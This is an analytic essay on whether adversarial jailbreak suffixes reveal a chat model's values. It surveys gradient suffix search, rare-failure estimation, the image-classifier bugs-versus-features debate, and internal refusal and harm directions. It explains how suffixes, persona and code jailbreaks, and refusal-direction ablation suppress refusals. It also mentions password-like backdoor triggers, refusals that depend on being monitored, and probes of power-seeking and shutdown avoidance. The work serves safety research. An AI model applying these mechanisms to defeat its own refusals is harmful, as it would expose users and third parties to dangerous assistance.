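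Zou and colleagues used a guided search. If it runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 suffixes in each, it also makes 256,000 trials, but the count of 18 bits is too low for two reasons. First, each round starts from the best suffix so far. Choosing one candidate out of 512 can contribute 9 bits, so 500 rounds could in principle contribute 4,500, far more than the suffix can hold. Second, the search uses gradients to choose candidates, and each gradient estimates the effect of all 640,000 possible single-token swaps before any are tested. The search can therefore reach suffixes much rarer than one in 256,000, and we can no longer infer how rare they are from the number of trials.

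It is also unclear whether to attribute the information in a gradient to the attacker or the model. The attacker chooses the target, but the gradient is computed from the model's own weights. Counting all 299 bits as the attacker's contribution would ignore the model's role, while counting only the few words of the target would leave out the search.

A rough comparison with the output is still possible. The 19-digit number that Llama produced carries about 63 bits, and nothing in its training favoured that number over any other, so the attackers must have supplied all 63. In case A, the attackers search only for an opening in which the model agrees to help. If the model would have agreed once in a thousand attempts anyway, making agreement nearly certain takes only about 10 bits.

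The tutorial that follows is hundreds of tokens long. At the rate Fort measured on the smallest Pythia model, a 20-token suffix could determine two or three arbitrary tokens. The rate would differ for a large chat model and for ordinary English, but the suffix is clearly too short to specify a whole tutorial. In case A, then, the attacker made the decision to help, and the model produced the tutorial. This is good evidence that the model can explain how to hotwire a car, but weak evidence that it values helping thieves, because its values would have been reflected in the decision.

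The attacker supplied even more in Zou and colleagues' version of case B, because the target was itself a harmful sentence. Hostile text would reveal more about the model's values if the search had rewarded only something unrelated to hostility, such as length.

### Effort as a guide

Turning violent over a mild insult reveals much more about a person than turning violent only after being drugged, because few people would attack someone over a mild insult, but a strong enough drug might make almost anyone violent. By the same reasoning, a model that gives in to a polite second request looks worse than one that gives in only after hundreds of rounds of optimization against its weights.

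This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the effort needed depends partly on the attacker. The improved search in *Claudini* sharply raised the success rate against one open model, even though the model and whatever it values stayed the same.

The effort needed to elicit a behaviour can also be a poor guide to how often it occurs naturally. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained Llama model than in its pretrained version. They conjectured that safety training might make bad behaviour less frequent but also more distinct, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt does more to bring it out. If so, a safety-trained model could misbehave less in ordinary use and still be easier to push into misbehaving with the right prompt.

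In case C, high effort would be misleading. Someone who trains a model to misbehave when it sees a random string can make the string as hard to guess as a strong password. A search might never find it, so an assessor who judged by effort would call the model safe, even though its training directly caused the bad behaviour.

A fairer test would compare how much searching it takes to make the same model produce a harmful sentence and a harmless one that was equally improbable before the attack. If the harmful sentence took much less effort, something about the model would need explaining. If both took about the same effort, the attack would look like a general way to control outputs, as it did with the 19-digit number.

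Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can mislead by finding behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing behaviour because it is run in the wrong place or stopped too early. To fill in the most informative row of the table, the one about ordinary prompts, an assessor has to estimate what a model does when nobody is attacking it.

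### Estimating what happens without an attacker

Giving a model many ordinary prompts and counting the failures is unlikely to reveal very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict these rare failures from small tests. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that draws a refusal nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, which provides more information than recording that it failed. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

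1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

With a million prompts at one in a million each, this comes to about 63%, even though no single prompt is dangerous.

To extrapolate, the team converted each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the log of the number of prompts. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests designed to extract instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

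Those requests came from simulated attackers, so they don't measure natural failures. A second set of experiments comes closer. The team generated 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. But a model that can act may not do what its multiple-choice answers suggest. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test.

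Developers may be able to estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* describes a method that blends a model with a less safe variant of itself, measures how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extrapolates from the trend to estimate the original model's rate. For Qwen 3 4B, this required 30 times fewer sampled responses than counting failures directly.

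The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has studied whether adversarial search itself can produce an estimate of a natural rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an input *x* in ordinary use, and *q*(*x*) its probability under a search that favours inputs likely to cause the failure. The natural failure rate is then

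the average, over inputs drawn from *q*, of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) × [1 if the model fails on *x*, otherwise 0].

If the search makes an input a million times more common than it would naturally be, a failure on that input counts for only a millionth as much. Case A has no such correction. Kolter's demonstration shows that a suffix works, but not how much the search increased the chance of encountering one.

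Wu and Hilton tested the idea on models with only one, two or four layers. They ran each model on about four billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities of its output tokens, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to work. Both importance sampling methods, one of which adapted the gradient search of Zou and colleagues, clearly outperformed ordinary sampling.

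The team also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to rare outputs, which doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. This was less accurate, but it might help where searching for such an input is hopeless. A secure hash function scrambles data irreversibly, so nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A password-like trigger in case C poses a similar problem. So far the work covers only tiny models, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and single tokens of output, so it is still far from estimating how often a chat model would help a criminal.

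Another approach keeps the search but restricts it to prompts that an ordinary person might write. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce had already trained language models as "investigators" that write readable prompts to draw out a chosen behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that theirs succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful ones. Transluce then developed the propensity bound, or PRBO, to guide investigators toward behaviour so rare that they would otherwise get no feedback. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. For a prompt *x*, the method samples a response *y* from *q*, a distribution that shows the behaviour more readily than the model under test, *p*, and rewards the investigator with

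λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*).

*S* measures how well the response matches a description of the behaviour, and λ sets how much that counts. The other two terms lower the reward if the model under test would be much less likely to give that response. An investigator can therefore improve its prompts before the model has misbehaved. The average reward cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of *e*^(λ*S*) over the model's own responses, so a high reward guarantees that the model has some tendency toward the behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which describes the project, investigators found models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. The tests covered open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

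*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One model answered a question about cleaning grout with a sexual advance. Another replied in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat. The Russian reply seems merely erratic, closer to what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a benign failure than to the pursuit of a bad goal. The team sampled many responses to similar prompts and found that some behaviours appeared 1% of the time and others consistently.

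These failures would shift the assessor's odds much more than a failure caused by a suffix would, because no attacker had to add nonsense to get them. But the percentages apply only to prompts that a search selected. They don't measure how often people send such prompts, and a search can still find wording that is natural but very unusual. Anthropic urges similar caution about the rates from its own automated audits, which are designed to find interesting failures and often use scenarios tailored to the model.

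Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, reduced this problem by searching for whole categories of request. Their program proposes a description, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, generates many realistic requests that fit it, and scores how badly the model's replies violate a principle. A category that scores badly is more worrying than a single bad prompt because new users can easily send requests that fit it. Across seven models and 12 principles, the method found failures with fewer requests than random sampling. For instance, requests for predictions about technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity when the requests were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

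The most direct check is to compare forecasts with what happens after release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* did this for several categories of unwanted behaviour, using forecasts from simulated ordinary use. Among categories whose rates changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of deliberately challenging prompts were correct in 7 of the 13, little better than chance.

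## Whether the nonsense carries information: the debate over image classifiers

Failure rates don't explain why a meaningless input works. The input might contain a pattern that the model uses because it is informative, or it might exploit a flaw unrelated to anything in the training data. In the first case, the model is doing what it learned in training, however absurd the result, so "malfunction" may be the wrong word. Researchers have studied this question most closely in image classifiers.

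In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial changes work by altering patterns that really do predict the right label. Training for accuracy pushes a classifier to use every such pattern, whether or not people can see it. For example, if a faint texture predicts "cat", the network will use it as well as the cat's ears, and an attacker can change the network's label by altering the texture without moving the ears.

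### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The theory's definitions cover the simplest case, in which every picture *x* belongs to one of two classes and its label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over labelled pictures and ρ is a positive number. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change δ that the attacker can make:

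E[min over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ,

where Δ(*x*) is the set of changes open to the attacker and γ is positive. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, even with γ set to 0.

Suppose *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.3 for a faint texture, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8 in any picture. The average under attack is then −0.5, so the texture points to the wrong class. If the animal's outline averages 0.6 and the attacker can lower it by only 0.1, its average is still at least 0.5 under attack, and it still points to the right class.

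In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that these definitions are too easy to satisfy. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that gives the same values on all real pictures, so every set of pictures has non-robust features by definition. The case for the theory therefore depends on its experiments.

### The relabelling experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

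1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, choose a wrong class and search for a tiny change that makes the classifier assign it.
3. Relabel the altered photograph with that wrong class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the relabelled photographs alone.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks wrong, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as aeroplanes. If the tiny changes exploited only flaws in the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful from them. But when Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the second classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of animal photographs in nine groups,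 it reached 87.9%. Classifiers trained on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

The researcher Gabriel Goh explored a loophole in random relabelling. The visible animals no longer predict the labels, but a change that pushes a picture towards "cat" might make it very slightly more catlike in ways a person could in principle recognise. The new classifier could learn from that trace of a robust feature.

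A second version of the experiment closes the loophole by labeling every image as the next class in a fixed order, so birds are labeled "cat" and cats are labeled "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would then call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The classifier trained on these labels still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so it often followed the hidden pattern rather than the visible animal.

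A separate experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the data. The team began with a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the robust classifier's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted pictures made up a "robust" dataset. The team then repeated the process with an ordinary classifier to make a "non-robust" dataset. The table shows how new classifiers performed on ordinary test photographs, with no attack and with attacks of two sizes.

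| Training | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures was thus enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust classifier, which suggests that the data contribute to the weakness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) weakened this result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, where they repeated the experiment with a different kind of attack. At one attack strength, a network trained on a robust dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the network had relearned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed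 to lack them.

Non-robust features also seem to affect classification when nobody is attacking the network. In *Natural Jammers* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust network was right on another 4.3%. When the team filtered out fine detail from that 4.3%, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right, so the detail had apparently caused these errors. But any two networks will disagree about some photographs, so non-robust features may not explain all of the 4.3%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also common in medical images.

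### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of responses to the theory. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly, then used it to label the training set and kept only the 18,768 photographs that the network had labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these photographs, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

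Wallace's explanation is that wrong labels carry information about the network that assigned them. If the first network labels a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, the second can learn that association from the mistake. Learning from another network's outputs is called distillation. One network even learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy from pictures of clothing labelled by a digit-reading network.

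The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted most of this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and replied that distilling features from one network into another was their own hypothesis. They argued that a second network could not do well on real photographs by copying features that were useless on such photographs. This seems right, but Wallace's result still shows that learning from mislabelled pictures is less surprising than it first appears.

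Nakkiran's experiment was a more direct challenge, because it produced adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing. The standard search changes a picture *x* so as to lower *L*(*f*, *x*, *t*), a score that is low when the network *f* is confident of the wrong class *t*. On the way, it may add real traces of that class. For instance, a search that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, and searched for changes that lowered

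*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*).

The second term is low when the other ten networks still give the correct label *y*, so the search looks for changes that fool *f* alone.

Under one common limit on how much an image could be changed, these attacks fooled the target network *f* 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For standard attacks, the second figure was 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class relabelled as the next. Training on standard adversarial examples gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while training on the non-transferring ones gave 2.5%. The network trained on the non-transferring examples had learned to match the visible animals to their new labels, so it classified cats as deer.

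Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each picture was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate black from white even under very large attacks, with changes of 0.9, and a network learned something close to this rule after one pass through the data. With further training, the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 could then reverse its answer on almost any picture. The weakness here came from overfitting, which means the network had fitted accidents of its training set.

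Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, which is why fixing flaws in networks won't remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool other networks. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

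That left open how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues use "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that doesn't add or remove features of the data. To identify bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output. They scaled the result so that 1 means the output changed as much as it differs between two ordinary pictures, one from each class, and 0 means it didn't change.

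For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the mix of bugs and features depended on how strong the attack was. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most one level out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. At eight levels, only 0.2% did. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, while attackers allowed larger changes mostly manipulate features. Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct answer for about 86% of Nakkiran-style examples, whereas 95% of standard ones kept the wrong label.

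The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still work when slightly changed, cut the share of bugs at the weakest attack from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate features, but adversarial training roughly quadrupled it. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum, so the threshold of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

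### Usefulness under other ways of learning

A pattern can predict a picture's label without carrying much information about what the picture shows. If somebody stamps a small square on every training photograph of a truck, a classifier will learn that the square means "truck". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts of this sort. They proposed that a real feature should be useful under many ways of learning, as the features people rely on seem to be.

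They built robust and non-robust datasets by the same method as Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the networks learned to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify objects from what each network had learned, and divided that accuracy by the accuracy achieved after training on normal photographs.

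In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79.1% of normal performance, compared with 30.7% for non-robust features. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. The poor transfer is hard to explain if the attacks manipulate patterns that any good learner would find in photographs.

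This shows that non-robust features are narrower than robust ones, but not that classifiers are wrong to use them. A classifier's task is to predict labels, and these features do predict labels on new photographs. A doctor could reasonably rely on a sign that identifies one disease and is useless for anything else. Li and colleagues ask whether a feature captures what a picture is about, which is a stricter standard than usefulness for one task.

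### Interference between features

Another explanation starts from how networks store what they learn. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions to put them in. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When the network reads off how strongly feature *j* is present, it gets

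*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over every other feature *i*,

where *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *v*ᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because an ordinary picture contains few features at once. But if an attacker slightly activates 50 features at a strength of 0.2, and each overlaps with *j* by 0.1, the interference adds up to 1. The network then responds as though feature *j* were fully present in a picture that contains no trace of it.

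Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did, which fits the theory. But nobody could vary superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not say how much of the classifier's vulnerability superposition causes.

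In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 attacks on a small network all failed when the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes apart. In larger image classifiers, the overlaps between classes helped predict what an attack would do. For example, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The team concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but did not show that vulnerability requires it.

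Interference is also an alternative explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. In the small networks, attacks transferred only 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement of features to chance, but 98% of the time when the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Networks trained on similar data could therefore share a flaw. This is a problem for Crawford and colleagues' measure, which counts an attack as using features of the data if it affects several copies of a network.

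The superposition and feature accounts may be partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from relabelled adversarial pictures because the attacks combine useful features that interfere with each other. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the weak ones, leaving fewer features to pack together. But Elimadi had defined the weak features as the non-robust ones, so the experiment illustrates the link but doesn't show that it holds for real photographs.

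### Artefacts, and what people can see

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the way a system processes its input. Lens flare is an example from photography. The bright spots can be mistaken for objects in the scene, but a person who understands lenses can use them to work out where the sun was. On this view, we have to understand how the network produces a pattern before we can decide whether to trust it, and calling it a bug or a feature isn't enough. Interference between features would fit Buckner's description well, because it depends on both the picture and the way the network stores information.

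People are also slightly sensitive to these patterns. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. Changes optimised to fool several networks at once also made people more likely to choose the wrong class. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the first slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels out of 255.

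These effects on people are far weaker than those on networks, whose answers may change completely. But they suggest that some adversarial changes contain something people also respond to, if only faintly, so "meaningless" is partly a matter of degree. They provide little evidence about bugs of Nakkiran's kind, which don't even transfer between networks.

### From a feature to a value

Even if Ilyas and colleagues were right about every adversarial image, it would follow only that classifiers treat certain faint patterns as evidence for a label, not that they value those patterns. An image classifier gives one answer per picture and does nothing to make one outcome more likely than another, so it may have no goals at all. The people who found one picture slightly more catlike were also responding to a faint pattern, and nobody would infer from this that they wanted cats or the pattern.

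An argument from features to values needs two more premises. The pattern must guide the system's choices, and the system must seek the pattern for its own sake, not as a sign of something else.

Suppose engineers build a classifier into a robot that fetches cups. Someone puts a sticker with an adversarial pattern on a shoe, and the robot brings the shoe. The pattern influenced the robot's choice, so the first premise holds, at least in this case. But the obvious explanation is that the robot was looking for a cup and mistook the shoe for one, which would mean that it had the goal its engineers intended and its perception was at fault.

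To test the second premise, the engineers could give the robot better evidence by letting it feel the shoe's shape or look at it from the side without the sticker. If the robot then puts the shoe down and keeps looking for a cup, the sticker mattered only as a sign of a cup. If it can tell that the shoe is not a cup and still prefers it to real cups, the robot has come to seek the sticker itself.

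This test works only if the robot has another way to recognise a cup. If it judges success entirely by the classifier's score, no further evidence can correct it, and "it wants cups" and "it wants whatever raises the score" predict the same behaviour. The value reading is strongest in this case, because on the representational account the score is the inner state that ranks outcomes, so anything that reliably raises it is arguably part of what the robot values. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the robot's idea of a cup would also include patterns that people can't see, so it was never pursuing quite what its engineers had in mind.

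Even then, the failure would show that an intended value had the wrong content, not that there was a hidden wish for something else. Bugs could have the same practical effect, because a robot searching hard enough for high scores might find a flaw as easily as a feature. The same ambiguity arises in case D, with the noise-like image.

### What each answer would mean for case A

A chat model makes a choice when it refuses or helps, so the suffix in case A influences at least one decision. If the suffix works by carrying information, the next question is what that information is.

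A nonsense suffix might mean, to the model, that the request is harmless. Language models can respond to some strings that look like nonsense to people as though they had a definite meaning, so a suffix could amount to a false statement that no human reader can detect. The model would then have the same excuse as the nurse misled by swapped labels.

The suffix might instead indicate to the model that nobody is monitoring the conversation. The model's refusals would then appear to depend on being monitored, like the honesty of the watched clerk, which would support the value reading. Or the suffix might only make agreement more likely as the next piece of text, which would be little evidence about the model's values either way. The feature theory is compatible with all of these possibilities, so proving it would not settle whether the value reading or the malfunction reading is right.

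If suffixes exploit bugs, we can't learn anything about the model's values by interpreting the nonsense. But this wouldn't show that the values are good. A bug might disable refusal in a model that is otherwise well-meaning, or in one that was always willing to help criminals. To tell these apart, an assessor would have to look at what the model does once refusal has failed. Interference would leave the same uncertainty, since many tokens might each weaken refusal slightly without any meaning that the request is acceptable.

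The suffixes that Zou and colleagues found worked on several companies' models, so they probably didn't exploit quirks of a single network. But models trained on similar text might share flaws as well as features, so a suffix could work on several models without carrying information.

The image results also may not carry over to text. An attacker who can make only tiny changes to a photograph has to leave its visible content almost intact. An attacker who adds a suffix also leaves the original request intact, but can put anything in the suffix's 20 or so tokens. In the robustness formula, Δ(*x*) would contain every possible string of that length, including lies in plain English.

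A version of the relabelling experiment could test the feature theory on suffixes. Researchers would collect harmful requests with suffixes that make a model treat them as harmless, and label them "harmless". They would also collect harmless requests with suffixes that make the model refuse, and label those "harmful". They would then train a new classifier on these examples and test it on ordinary requests. If the classifier learned only from the requests themselves, it would get nearly every answer wrong. If it was often right, the suffixes must contain patterns that distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. That would be good evidence that the original model had mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one, an error of belief that a model with good values could make.

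## What the input changes inside a language model

The relabelling experiment would test indirectly whether a suffix makes a model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. Researchers can also look for the mistake inside the model, by measuring its activity as it reads. In case A there are at least four places where the suffix could act, and they support different readings:

- It could stop the model recognising that the request is harmful. The model's values might then be fine, like those of the nurse misled by swapped labels.
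- It could leave recognition intact but block the step from recognition to refusal. This fits the malfunction reading, though some people would conclude that the model doesn't care about harm.
- It could shift the persona. Whether that counts against the model's values depends on whether the network or the persona holds them.
- It could change what the model is pursuing, so that the model now works towards harm. This is the closest to the value reading, although the new goal might last only as long as the suffix is there.

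### The refusal direction

A language model updates each token's embedding layer by layer, and concepts often correspond to directions in the resulting activity.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activity over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

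*r* = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions.

They did this at every layer and at each template token. Template tokens are fixed markers that follow the user's message and show the model that its reply comes next. From these candidates, the team chose the direction that worked best for switching refusal on and off. To remove it, they replaced every internal state *x* with

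*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*,

where *u* is *r* scaled to length 1.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing this one direction largely disabled refusal. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote an article falsely accusing a US president of heroin addiction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models.

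The team then ran the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with a random suffix and with one adversarial suffix. Activity along the refusal direction was high in the first two cases, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

This shows that the suffix suppressed something needed for refusal, but it doesn't show what that was. Arditi and colleagues warned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. If it represents harm, the suffix kept the model from detecting the harm, but if it represents the decision to refuse, the model may have detected the harm anyway.

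### Recognising harm without refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so to separate harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's message, the model's activity on the accepted harmful requests resembled its activity on other harmful requests. At the last template token, just before the reply, it resembled the activity on other accepted requests. The model apparently represents harm at the end of the message and its decision whether to refuse a few tokens later.

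To test whether a model represents harm separately from refusal, researchers used a question that reverses the usual link between the two. They told the model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Pushing the model's activity along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes models refuse ordinary requests. In Llama 2 the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

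Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Even training a model to accept harmful instructions left its harm signal largely unchanged. This may resolve a conflict that Arditi and colleagues noticed between their results and earlier work by Andy Zou and others, which had found that suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. If harm and refusal have separate directions, a suffix can suppress the refusal signal without suppressing the harm signal.

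The order of the tokens is another reason to expect this. In these models, activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activity at the request's last word. If that activity already represents the request as harmful, the suffix can't remove that representation. It can only change how the representation affects processing at later tokens.

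Readable jailbreaks vary more in their internal effects. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Assigning the model a lawless persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewriting the request in milder terms suppressed only the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. The harm signal came back as the model wrote its reply, though more weakly for the code attack. The team concluded that a model can recognise harmful content while producing it.

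Their harm direction for replies came from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may track only the text's topic. But the team also trained the models so that activity along the harm and refusal directions rose together, and this cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of four to five. This result fits the idea that the models had been recognising harm without using that information to refuse, though the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which could explain some of the improvement.

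Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 open models. For each pair of models, A and B, they took the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. Let π(A) be the probability that A's internal score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and π(B) the same for B. They calculated

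Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

If both scores depend only on the prompt, Π is 0, because a score that ranks A's refusals highly must rank B's low. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive. Π was 0.04 at the end of the user's message and 0.23 at the end of the template, so the two places carry different signals. For comparison, a direct measure of how likely each model was to begin with a refusal gave 0.45.

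However, the harm signal was fragile. The test used requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. Zhao and colleagues' detector scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. A high score could therefore reflect little more than words that are typical of harmful prompts. Mishra and colleagues did not test optimized suffixes, but the same doubt applies to them because a suffix also changes the text a detector reads.

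### How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

If the model still represents the request as harmful, something must stop that representation from producing a refusal. A model moves information between tokens by attention, in which each token collects a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced this flow in Gemma2-2B, using 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions.

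Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and cut the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they cut the flow to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they cut it elsewhere. Cutting the flow to the template tokens still defeated most attacks for most suffixes when the researchers wrote an agreement into the start of the reply themselves, so the attacks did not fail just because the model no longer began by agreeing.

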